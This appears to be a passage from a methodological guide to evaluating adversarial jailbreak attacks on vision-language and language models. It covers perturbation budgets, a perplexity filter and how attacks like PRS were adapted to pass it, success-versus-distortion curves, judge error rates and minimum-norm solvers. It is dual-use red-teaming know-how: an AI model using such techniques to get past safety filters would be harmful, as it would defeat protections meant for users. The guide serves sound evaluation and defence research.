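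Saving an image can also change the perturbation, because ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers. A limit of 0.05 is 12.75 steps, so a pixel that starts at 100 may rise to 112.75, which rounds to 113, just over the limit. Rounding can also erase very small changes. If the L2 distance of 0.86 for LLaVA refers to a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is only about 0.6 of a step, and saving the image could remove much of the perturbation. Researchers should therefore save and reload the image before measuring its distortion and testing the attack.

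### Distortion allowed and distortion used

The amount an attack is allowed to change an image can be very different from the amount it actually changes it. VIP is a privacy attack that hides a chosen object from a vision-language model while leaving the rest of the picture readable. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran it on 1,000 photographs under two L∞ limits and with no limit. In the table, a lower detection rate means a stronger attack, while higher SSIM and lower LPIPS mean the image is closer to the original.

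| Model | L∞ limit | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 0.2 (51/255) | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 0.2 (51/255) | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

With no limit, the attack produced better-looking images on both models than with a limit of 0.2, and on BLIP2-T5 it also hid the object more often. The limit of 20/255 gave the best-looking images, but the attack was much weaker.

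Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the result to texture. A perturbation is easier to see in a uniform area than in a detailed one, so a single limit for every pixel can rule out large changes where they would be hard to notice while still permitting conspicuous ones elsewhere. The search also stops once the model fails to detect the object, so an attack with no limit doesn't necessarily make the largest changes it could.

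Removing the limit doesn't always help. In the same study, an older attack called PRM had an SSIM of about 0.99 with its standard limit and between 0.67 and 0.78 without one. An attack labelled "unconstrained" may therefore distort images slightly or severely, so a fair comparison reports the measured distortion of the final images as well as the limit.

### Length, edit distance and fluency

Text has no standard equivalent of ε. The simplest budget is length, the number of tokens an attacker may add or change. When Carlini and colleagues allowed ten times as many tokens in their test cases with known solutions, the share of cases solved rose from 11.1% to 30.6% for an attack called ARCA and from 3.1% to 9.5% for another called GBDA. But a length limit doesn't distinguish 20 tokens of gibberish from 20 tokens of ordinary prose.

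Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original request into the attack. Adding 20 tokens to the end of a request takes 20 edits. Rewording a long request could take far more, even if the result reads naturally. This measure therefore tends to favour attacks that add a string of tokens over those that rewrite the request.

A fluency limit instead asks whether the text resembles ordinary writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict. If each target model measures perplexity for itself, the limit changes from one model to the next. Boreiko and colleagues avoid this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by using one table of two-word frequencies for every target. (Strictly, the table counts pairs of tokens.)

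They built the table from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code. The probability that one token follows another is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first token occurs. The researchers add one to each pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter then examines every run of eight tokens in a prompt, which contains seven pairs with probabilities P₁ to P₇:

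perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt passes if the perplexity of every run is below 38,276, a threshold chosen to accept 99.9% of natural text. A run can pass with an occasional very unlikely pair, but it fails if too many of its pairs are very unlikely. For example, if six pairs in a run each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the run passes. If all seven have a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the run fails.

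### Adapting each attack to the common limit

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. PRS, a random-search attack, adds a string of tokens and tries random substitutions in it. GCG also adds a string but uses gradients to choose the substitutions. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request in fluent prose. AutoDAN and BEAST are also designed to produce fluent text.

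The researchers ran the attacks without the filter, then checked which of the finished prompts would pass it. Separately, they changed each attack to search only for prompts that would pass the filter. The table gives the average ASR across the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter applied afterwards | Attack adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
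| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the paper's ten individual results; the paper prints 9%, which appears to be their sum.

Filtering the finished prompts makes PRS look useless and puts it behind PAIR, but after adaptation to the filter, PRS leads PAIR by 69 percentage points. The original version of PRS was not designed to avoid rare pairs, so its failure under the filter shows only that it was optimized without that constraint. On Llama2-7b, adaptation reduced the median perplexity of its prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. The limit still lowered PRS's success on that model from 82% to 63%.

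The quality of the adaptation matters too, because a careless one could have made the filter seem much more effective than it was. Boreiko and colleagues tried several versions of each attack and kept the best. Their first adaptations of PRS were weaker, and they settled on the final version after talking to PRS's original developers.

The adapted PRS text passes this filter but still looks like a jumble of words, though its neighbouring tokens occur together more often. The result therefore applies to attackers who face an automatic filter of this kind, and a human reader might still notice the attack. In a smaller test with 50 requests, a stricter threshold that accepts only 95% of natural text held PRS to roughly 25% or less on Llama2-7b. But stricter filters also block more honest users, and even the original threshold rejected 29.0% of the test requests in German and 68.7% in Finnish,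 compared with 0.3% in English.

The same rule applies to images. A researcher comparing attacks at 16/255 should rerun each search within that limit. Clipping finished images from an unconstrained attack to 16/255, or counting every image over the limit as a failure, would repeat the mistake of filtering PRS afterwards. Either shortcut could make a strong attack look weak because its search didn't account for the limit.

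## Plotting success against distortion

A success-versus-distortion curve plots an attack's ASR against the perturbation budget, ε, with a new search at each value of ε. Plotting a curve for each attack shows the budgets at which their ranking changes. Dong and colleagues used such curves to compare 16 defences of image classifiers under 15 attacks. They also plotted success against attack strength, meaning the number of search steps or queries.

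### Drawing the curve

A researcher comparing several image attacks on one model can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the requests, the judge, the starting image, the number of search steps and the model's settings, and keep them the same for every attack and every budget.
2. Choose a grid of budgets that includes 0 and the unconstrained limit of 255/255. Doubling works well: 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 255.
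3. Run each attack's search again from the start at every budget.
4. At every budget, also test random noise of the same size.
5. Plot all the attacks and the noise on the same axes.

The result at ε = 0 is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully when the image is unaltered, and it can be high. Kim and colleagues attacked two vision-language models at ε = 32/255 and tested them on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe. The attack scored 83.6% on InstructBLIP and 58.6% on LLaVA-1.5, but the unaltered image already scored 62.1% and 16.9%. The attack therefore added 41.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 but only 21.5 on InstructBLIP, even though its final score was higher on InstructBLIP.

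The grid also has to cover the budgets where the curve rises. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* includes attacks that only had to make a model misdescribe a picture. At ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), the smallest budget tested, they succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models. Almost all of the rise happened below the first point on the grid, so the curves are nearly flat.

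A fixed number of steps can prevent a search from using all of a large budget. Fifty steps of 1/255 can't move a pixel by more than 50/255, so searches at 64/255 and 255/255 would produce the same image. The curve would level off because the search ran out of steps, even if more distortion would have helped. A researcher can avoid this by using larger steps at larger budgets and checking at each budget that the loss has stopped falling. The loss is the number that the search minimizes, such as how unlikely the model is to produce a chosen harmful sentence.

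Making one image at 64/255 and shrinking its perturbation to fit the smaller budgets would save computation. But as with clipping a finished image, a failure would be very weak evidence that the attack can't succeed at the smaller budget, although a success would prove that it can.

The noise control separates the effect of the search from the effect of degrading the picture. The simplest version moves every colour value up or down by ε at random, which uses the whole L∞ budget. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) included Gaussian noise in its tests of models that rate images. The attacks in these tests try to raise a picture's rating, so they are not jailbreaks. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated the safety of unsafe images out of 100. The unaltered images averaged 27.9, and noise alone raised that by 5.2 points. Two attacks adapted from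 earlier work, AttackVLM-ii and Chain of Attack, raised it by 4.9 and 4.1 points, and would have looked mildly effective without the noise result. The paper's own attack raised the average by 55.4 points, far more than noise can explain.

Dong and colleagues' attack-strength curves show how efficient an attack is, which budget curves leave out. If one attack breaks a model in ten steps and another needs 100, their budget curves could be identical when both are given 100 steps. For the strength curves, Dong and colleagues held ε at 8/255 under L∞ on small photographs and varied the number of steps or queries, up to 20,000 for some attacks. For the budget curves, they held the strength fixed and varied ε.

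Dong and colleagues drew their budget curves differently from the ones described here. They found the smallest budget that worked for each image, then counted the images whose smallest budget was at or below each ε. Their curves can never fall, because an image that counts at 8/255 also counts at 16/255. When a fresh search is run at every ε instead, the curve can fall, and a fall is often a sign of a problem with the search or the measurement.

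### Why success can fall as the budget grows

Because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, the best attainable loss can't get worse as ε grows. The measured ASR can still fall, because the search may not find the best image and because the ASR depends on how a judge rates the model's answers to the test requests, not directly on the loss. The table lists four ways this can happen and how to recognise each one.

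| Cause | What happens at the larger budget | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search | The search ends at a worse image than it could have reached | The final loss is higher than at the smaller budget |
| Overfitting | The image fits the search's example sentences too closely | The loss falls on those examples but rises on new ones |
| Poor transfer | The image fits the model used in the search too closely | Success rises on that model but falls on the target |
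| Loss and judge disagree | The image produces more of something that the judge doesn't count | The loss falls on new examples too, but the judge counts fewer successes |

These checks need little extra computation because the search already calculates the loss. If a paper reports only the ASR, readers cannot tell a failed search from overfitting.

In classifier tests on ImageNet, Dong and colleagues found that a basic gradient attack transferred less well than two variants designed for transfer. The variants had no advantage on the much smaller CIFAR-10 photographs. They suggest that larger images give the basic attack more room to overfit the model it uses for the search. A larger ε also gives an attack more room, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

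An attacker can fall back on an image made at a smaller budget, so a researcher can add a second line that shows the best result at or below each budget. This line never falls. Choosing the best image by its score on the test requests favors images that scored well by chance, so the researcher should choose it using a separate set of requests. The original curve should also stay on the plot, because the second line hides failed searches.

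### A success rate that peaks at 64/255

Kim and colleagues measured how the success of their attack, Benign-to-Toxic, changed with ε. The attack makes a universal image that pushes a model towards toxic words even after harmless text. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The row for ε = 0 comes from the paper's main results.

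| ε | LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | InstructBLIP, AdvBench | InstructBLIP, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9% | 39.2% | 62.1% | 56.3% |
| 16/255 | 52.1% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 76.0% |
| 32/255 | 57.9% | 70.5% | 80.8% | 86.0% |
| 64/255 | 81.4% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| 255/255 | 66.9% | 64.0% | 82.9% | 81.5% |

The paper says that success on both models generally peaks at 64/255 and drops slightly when the perturbation has no limit, perhaps because of overfitting. Success on LLaVA-1.5 does peak at 64/255, but its drops of 14.5 and 16.5 points are not slight. Success on InstructBLIP barely changes from 32/255 upwards. Every search began from the same photograph of a panda, so a change of starting image can't explain the drops on LLaVA-1.5, though it might explain the drop in the older experiments by Qi and colleagues.

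The shape of the curve also depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues scored the same attack with Detoxify, a classifier that detects toxic language. On InstructBLIP and AdvBench, the Detoxify success rate was 10.8% at 16/255, 43.7% at 32/255, 39.0% at 64/255 and 5.4% with no limit. With Llama Guard 3, the unconstrained image had a success rate of 82.9%, that judge's highest for the same model and dataset. The rates can differ because Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and polite instructions for a crime are unsafe without being toxic. A researcher who used only Detoxify would conclude that removing the limit had ruined the attack.

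Chance in the search could explain much of the peak. In a separate test at 32/255, Kim and colleagues recorded the ASR after different numbers of search steps, which gives an attack-strength curve.

| Steps | LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| 3,000 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| 4,000 | 61.0% | 76.5% |
| 5,000 | 57.9% | 77.5% |

At the same ε, success on AdvBench fell by 23 points between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, which is more than either of the drops between 64/255 and the unconstrained limit. If stopping the search 1,000 steps earlier can change the score that much, one result per budget can't establish whether there is a peak or where it is. Running several searches at each budget, with different random choices, would settle both questions.

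The paper reports different results for the same budget. On LLaVA-1.5 and HarmBench at 32/255, the ASR is 70.5% in the budget table, 75.5% in the main results and 77.5% in the table of steps. For InstructBLIP on AdvBench at 32/255, the budget table appears to combine toxicity scores from a 4,000-step search with the 80.8% ASR from a 5,000-step search. Using the 4,000-step ASR of 85.0% would move that column's peak to 32/255.

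Kim and colleagues did not plot such a curve for the older attack that theirs improves on. They compared the two attacks only at 32/255, where the older one scored 25.5% against LLaVA-1.5 on AdvBench, 33 points behind the new one. The older attack might do better or worse at 64/255.

Wang and colleagues plotted their attack and its two strongest rivals together, across a range of budgets and four ways of rating image quality. Their attack led throughout and levelled off after 12/255, while the rivals got weaker at larger budgets. The researchers note that a larger budget can create visible flaws, which lower the score from a model that rates image quality. The rivals' searches didn't directly optimise that score, so their loss could improve while the score fell. Part of the widening gap comes from the rivals getting worse, so it would shrink if each rival could keep its best image from a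 smaller budget.

Small dips in success at larger budgets need no explanation when they are within the variation between runs. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacks that aimed for a chosen description scored 47.1% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at ε = 0.10 and 45.9% at 0.20. This 1.2-point dip is smaller than the standard deviations across four runs, which were 2.1 and 2.4 points.

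### Summarising a curve in one number

Readers often want a single number for each attack, such as the smallest budget at which it succeeds on half the requests. In the ten-request example from earlier, attack A reaches half at 12/255 and attack B at 20/255, so A looks stronger. If the threshold is 80% instead, B looks stronger, because it reaches 80% at 30/255 and A never does.

Thresholds also fail in some real cases. InstructBLIP gave unsafe answers to more than half the requests with an unaltered image, so any attack on it would reach a 50% threshold at ε = 0. A curve that rises and then falls can cross a threshold twice, as LLaVA-1.5's does at 75% on AdvBench. In Dong and colleagues' results, the median smallest perturbation under one attack was 0.030 for ordinary adversarial training and 0.037 for the TRADES defence. These medians make TRADES look better and don't show that it does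 worse at 0.15.

Another option is to divide the area under the curve by the width of the budget range, which gives the attack's average ASR over that range as a number from 0 to 1. If the smallest successful budget for each request is known, the average can be calculated directly. A request first broken at budget m counts as broken for the rest of the range, so it contributes (T − m)/T, where T is the largest budget in the range. A request that needs more than T contributes nothing. With T = 64/255, a request first broken at 4/255 contributes 60/64, or about 0.94. Averaging over the ten requests gives the following areas.

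| Largest budget in the range | Area for A | Area for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.26 | 0.08 | A |
| 32/255 | 0.38 | 0.32 | A |
| 64/255 | 0.48 | 0.59 | B |

The winner depends on whether the range ends above or below about 38/255, so a researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the curves could choose the winner. A logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each doubling of the budget takes up the same width, also changes the result because it gives more weight to small budgets. On that axis, the areas between 4/255 and 64/255 are 0.41 for A and 0.38 for B, so A leads even though the range still ends at 64/255.

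A coarse grid adds further error. If the researcher tested only 0, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and joined the points with straight lines, the areas up to 64/255 would be 0.51 and 0.60 instead of 0.48 and 0.59. An area is useful for summarising many curves, as long as the researcher fixes the range and scale in advance and also publishes the curves.

### How large a difference has to be

Each point on a curve is an estimate from a limited number of requests. Suppose A breaks 60 of 100 requests at some budget and B breaks 50. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of:

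0.60 − 0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.10 ± 0.14

The data are compatible with anything from a 4-point lead for B to a 24-point lead for A. With the 50 requests per model that Nguyen and colleagues used, the margin would be about 19 points. Narrowing it to 10 points would take roughly 190 requests.

The calculation doesn't account for both attacks being tested on the same requests. Some requests are easy for every attack and others are hard for all of them, and a paired test removes that shared variation. The usual paired test for success-or-failure results is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, each of those successes would be as likely to belong to A as to B. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

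Here are two ways in which A could break 60 requests and B 50.

| | Attacks mostly break the same requests | Attacks break unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 48 | 30 |
| Only A succeeds | 12 | 30 |
| Only B succeeds | 2 | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 38 | 20 |
| Paired 95% margin | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| Probability of a split this uneven by chance | 1.3% | 20% |

The 12 to 2 split in the first case is good evidence that A is stronger at this budget. The 30 to 20 split in the second is not, and pairing brings no benefit there. Both cases have the same success rates, so readers can run the test only if the paper publishes the result for each request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses unpaired tests and acknowledges that they treat prompts as independent. Unpaired tests often miss real differences when both sides of a comparison use the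 same prompts.

Testing at many budgets raises the chance of a false positive. If two attacks are equally good and a researcher runs eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 34%. Tests along a curve share the same requests, so the true figure is lower, but a significant difference at only one budget is still weak evidence. The researcher can name one main budget in advance, or repeatedly draw random samples of the requests, recalculate both curves each time and see how often the order or the area changes.

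None of these methods measures the effect of luck in the search. If all 100 requests use one universal image, a lucky search raises the score on many of them at once. In Kim and colleagues' main results, the standard deviation of the Llama Guard scores across three runs never exceeded 4 points, yet the score changed by more than 20 points when the search stopped at a different step. Researchers using universal images should repeat the whole search several times and report the spread between images as well as between requests.

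### Judge errors along the curve

A judge makes two kinds of error, and a curve can bend if either becomes more common as distortion grows. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of genuinely harmful answers that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one answer per request, the expected result is:

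expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives an expected ASR of 60%. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives an expected ASR of 46%. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a judge treats two sets of answers equally.

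Judges in real benchmarks can make many errors. The combination of automatic judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. At those rates, an attack that never worked would score 38%, and one that always worked would score 84%. If two attacks truly differed by 10 percentage points, their scores would differ by only 4.6. The attacks would still rank in the same order if the error rates were the same for both, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that the rates may vary between attacks.

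The same problem can arise between two budgets. The invented numbers below describe an attack whose true success rate is 40% at every ε. The judge's TPR stays at 0.90, but heavier distortion garbles the model's answers more, so the judge wrongly labels more of them as successes.

| ε | True ASR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40% | 0.05 | 39% |
| 32/255 | 40% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 64/255 | 40% | 0.20 | 48% |
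| 255/255 | 40% | 0.40 | 60% |

The measured curve rises by 21 points even though the attack gains nothing from the larger budget. A judge that misses more successes at larger budgets can create a false drop instead. If the judge's TPR fell to 0.60 at the unlimited budget while its FPR stayed at 0.05, the expected measured ASR at that budget would be 27%.

Experiments on text attacks make this concern plausible. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which confuse a model with nonsense strings may produce more of the incoherent answers that judges wrongly accept. They cite one judge that flagged answers containing only an end-of-text marker. Nguyen and colleagues found that two judges ranked a pair of attacks in opposite orders. A trained classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% and a fictional-story attack 0%, while a language model following a scoring guide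 gave them 2.7% and 37.3%. Unless the judges define success differently, at least one of them must be rating the attacks very differently from how a careful human reader would.

If the judge sees the image as well as the answer, the distortion can also affect its rating directly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, blurring the images lowered a Qwen-based judge's quality ratings by as much as 12 points. When scoring jailbreaks, it is safer to show the judge only the request and the answer, unless the answer makes no sense without the image.

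To check for these errors, people can label a random sample of answers at each budget, for every attack and for the noise control, without knowing where each answer came from. The sample must include answers that the judge rejected, because they are needed to estimate the TPR. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judging methods, reports recall and the false positive rate separately for this reason. It also counts partial successes as successes. The human labellers and the judge need to treat partial successes the same way.

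With both error rates in hand, a researcher can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the MLCommons error rates, the correction lowers a measured ASR of 60% to about 48%. It also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, which is 0.457 here. A margin of error of 10 points grows to 22, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. With a judge this inaccurate, the corrected curve may be too uncertain to rank attacks, and improving the judge would help more than adding budgets to the grid.

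## Finding the smallest perturbation that works

Instead of fixing a budget and counting successes, a researcher can search, request by request, for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. This is minimum-norm evaluation ("norm" is the mathematical term for a measure of size such as L∞ or L2). If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the problem for each request is:

minimise the size of δ, such that the attack succeeds with x + δ and every pixel of x + δ has a legal value

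A fixed-budget attack instead limits the size of δ and tries to maximize the chance of success within that limit.

### From single requests to a curve

Suppose d is the smallest perturbation that breaks a request. The request then counts as broken at every budget from d upwards, so the ASR at any budget is:

ASR(ε) = requests with d ≤ ε / all requests

This is the cumulative distribution of the minima, and plotting it against ε gives the success-versus-distortion curve. The earlier example with ten requests used this method.

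Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, point out that the main advantage of finding the smallest perturbation is that one evaluation gives the result at every budget, without rerunning the attack. Nobody has to choose a grid of budgets, so the comparison can't miss a point between two grid values where the methods' success rates cross.

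This curve matches one drawn from fresh searches at each budget only if every search is perfect.

### Three kinds of solver

Pintor and colleagues sort the gradient-based methods for this problem into three families. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that, when ε is measured in 255ths, an attack's loss is:

loss = 30 − 2ε − 0.1ε²

The attack succeeds once the loss reaches 0, so the true minimum is 10/255 (30 − 20 − 10 = 0). A solver has to find this minimum without the formula, using only the loss and its slope at the images it tries.

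Penalty methods minimise a combination of distortion and loss, such as ε² + c × loss. A larger c allows more distortion for the same drop in loss. With c = 4, the total is smallest at 6.7/255 and the attack fails. With c = 6, it is smallest at 15/255, where the attack works but uses 50% more distortion than necessary. With c = 5, the search stops at 10/255, the smallest perturbation that works.

The right c for one request can be wrong for another. If the loss had started at 40, the search with c = 5 would still have stopped at 10/255 and failed, because the request would have needed 12.4/255. Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack therefore repeats the search for each image with different values of c. Pintor and colleagues ran it with nine values, using up to 250 steps for each.

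Boundary methods look for the border between images that work and images that don't, then move along it towards the original. Some need a working image to start from, and repeatedly halve the gap between it and the original. Ten halvings reduce a gap of 255 steps to about a quarter of a step. Moving along the border may then lead to a closer working image in a different direction.

Shrinking-radius methods run projected gradient descent while changing the limit on the perturbation's size. Until its first success, the attack by Pintor and colleagues uses the slope of the loss to estimate the distance to the border. After that, it lowers the limit when the current image works and raises it when the image doesn't, in steps that get smaller over time. In the example, the loss starts at 30 and initially falls by 2 for each 1/255, so the first estimate is 15/255.

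| Round | Limit (in 255ths) | Loss | Result | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | −22.5 | Works | Shrink by 40% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 3.9 | Fails | Grow by 20% |
| 3 | 10.8 | −3.3 | Works | Shrink by 10% |
| 4 | 9.7 | 1.1 | Fails | Grow by 5% |
| 5 | 10.2 | −0.8 | Works | Stop |

The search returns 10.2/255, which is 2% above the true minimum. This run assumes the attack makes the best use of each limit. The real method takes only one gradient step per round, so it needs more rounds.

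### Every result is an upper bound

A working image proves that the true minimum is no larger than that image's distortion, but a smaller perturbation might also work. If the search is weak, the measured minima will be too large and the model will look more robust than it is.

Pintor and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, tuning each method separately for every image. The median L2 distortion was 4.22 with Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack, 1.34 with a boundary attack and 1.23 with Pintor and colleagues' own method. A researcher who had run only the penalty attack would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by a factor of more than three, and even 1.23 may be larger than the smallest distortion that works.

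How well an attack performs depends on its code as well as its method. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, including APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On a scale where 100% means matching the best known result on every image, the original APGD code scored 90.9% in one set of tests and a copy in a popular software library scored 26%. The copy restarted its search five times instead of once, so it ran out of computation before trying the smaller budgets.

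Upper bounds are easier to use for comparing attacks than for comparing models. If attack A breaks a request at 8/255 and attack B needs 12/255, A did better on that request, whatever the true minimum is. But if the measured minimum is 8/255 for one model and 12/255 for another, the search may only have been weaker on the second model.

### Scoring an attack against the best of a pool

Since nobody knows the true minima, Cinà and colleagues use the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool found for each image. They run every attack on every image with the same cap of 2,000 passes through the model, counting both forward passes and the backward passes that compute gradients. Scionis and colleagues call the curve built from these smallest perturbations the attack frontier.

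Each attack's score depends on the gap between its own curve and the frontier. The curves here show the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, so they fall as ε grows:

optimality = (R × T − area under the attack's curve) / (R × T − area under the frontier)

R is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before any attack, and T is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that matches the frontier at every budget scores 1, and one that never succeeds within T scores 0. For jailbreaks, R would be the share of requests that the model doesn't answer harmfully when the image is unaltered.

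Here is an invented example with four requests, all of which the model refuses at first.

| Request | Smallest ε for A (in 255ths) | Smallest ε for B (in 255ths) | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | Never | 32 | 32 |

With T = 32, a request first broken at budget m contributes 32 − m, or nothing if m is larger than 32. The frontier's total is 28 + 24 + 8 + 0 = 60, A's is 28 + 24 = 52, and B's is 22 + 12 + 8 = 42. Dividing by the frontier's total gives A a score of 0.87 and B a score of 0.70.

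A wins even though it never breaks request 4. That failure doesn't lower its score, because the frontier breaks request 4 only at the very end of the range. The score rewards small perturbations, so a researcher should report it alongside the share of requests that each attack can break at all. The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If a new attack broke request 1 at 2/255, the scores of both A and B would fall.

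In *AttackBench*, no attack scored 100%, although several came close. The best L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 scored 97.6%. Each attack did worse than some other attack on at least a few images, so it may help to combine them.

### Ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries

Scionis and colleagues built such combinations. They measure computation in queries, each a forward or backward pass through the model, and allow each attack run up to 1,000 queries per image. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run, or the extension of a run, that raises average optimality the most per extra query. They saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. The smallest L∞ ensemble uses 800 queries for the method by Pintor and colleagues and 3,200 for two versions of APGD adapted to search for the smallest perturbation.

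The researchers chose the ensembles using 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack over the whole curve and at the single reference budget that AutoAttack's users normally choose. The table shows how often the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. L1 is the sum of all the changes to an image.

| Distance | Over the whole curve | At the reference budget | Average gap at the reference budget |
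|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points, ensemble ahead |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points, ensemble ahead |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points, AutoAttack ahead |

Under L∞, the distance that most image jailbreaks use, AutoAttack was stronger at its reference budget on eight of the 13 classifiers, tied on four and weaker on one. The gaps were small. AutoAttack's largest lead was 0.9 percentage points, or nine of the 1,000 test images. But it also used less computation, averaging at most 6,691 queries per image on any classifier.

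This result makes sense because AutoAttack is designed for a single budget, while the ensembles are designed to work well at every budget. If a researcher has a good reason to care about one L∞ limit, a strong fixed-budget attack is still a sensible choice.

The whole-curve result under L∞ is less certain than it looks from the count of ten. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum perturbations, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. AutoAttack's average optimality on the 13 classifiers was 99.2%, compared with 99.6% for the ensemble. With scores that close, errors from the straight lines could have changed which scored higher in some of the individual comparisons.

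### Deciding when a jailbreak has succeeded

All of these results come from image classifiers, where success is unambiguous because the label is either right or wrong. The loss that Pintor and colleagues use is negative exactly when the label is wrong, so its sign alone determines whether the solver tightens the limit.

With a jailbreak, no loss value guarantees that a judge will accept the answer, so the solver has to generate answers and have them judged before each decision to shrink or grow the limit. This adds target calls that a classifier attack doesn't need.

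The answers can also vary between attempts, so a researcher needs a rule, such as counting an image as successful if at least five of ten answers are harmful. Under that rule, an image would pass 95% of tests if it produces harmful answers 70% of the time, 62% if it produces them half the time, and 3% if it produces them 20% of the time.

Even a 3% error rate matters when the search tests many images. If it tries 20 images that each produce harmful answers 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one passes by luck, and the search may record that image as the minimum. To correct for this, the search should test the final image again with ten new answers and go back to the next smallest candidate if it fails. The paper should also state its passing rule, because requiring one harmful answer in ten would give smaller minima than requiring five.

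### Bisection

Bisection can turn any fixed-budget attack into a search for the minimum. If the limit is a whole number of pixel steps, there are only 255 possible budgets. The researcher tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it each time. If the true minimum is 37/255, the search goes as follows:

128 works, 64 works, 32 fails, 48 works, 40 works, 36 fails, 38 works, 37 works

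This takes eight runs, the same number as the doubling grid from 2/255 to 255/255 described earlier, but finds the minimum to within a single step. It still takes a lot of computation if each request needs its own image. At 5,000 rounds per run, the number Qi and colleagues used, 100 requests would take four million rounds.

Bisection assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. If the run at 128/255 fails because the search ended at a poor perturbation, bisection will look only above 128/255 and never test 37/255, even if the attack would work there. Attacks can do worse at a larger budget, as happened in the tests by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues on Instruct-BLIP.

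Cinà and colleagues instead start L∞ attacks at 1/255, double the budget until the attack works, and then bisect. In the example, this would succeed at 64/255 and so never reach the bad run at 128/255. Getting to 37/255 would take 12 runs, but Cinà and colleagues allow ten, which would give 40/255. They also divide a fixed total of 2,000 passes among those runs, which leaves about 100 steps for each. That may be enough for a small classifier, but jailbreak searches often use thousands of steps.

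### Requests that the attack never breaks

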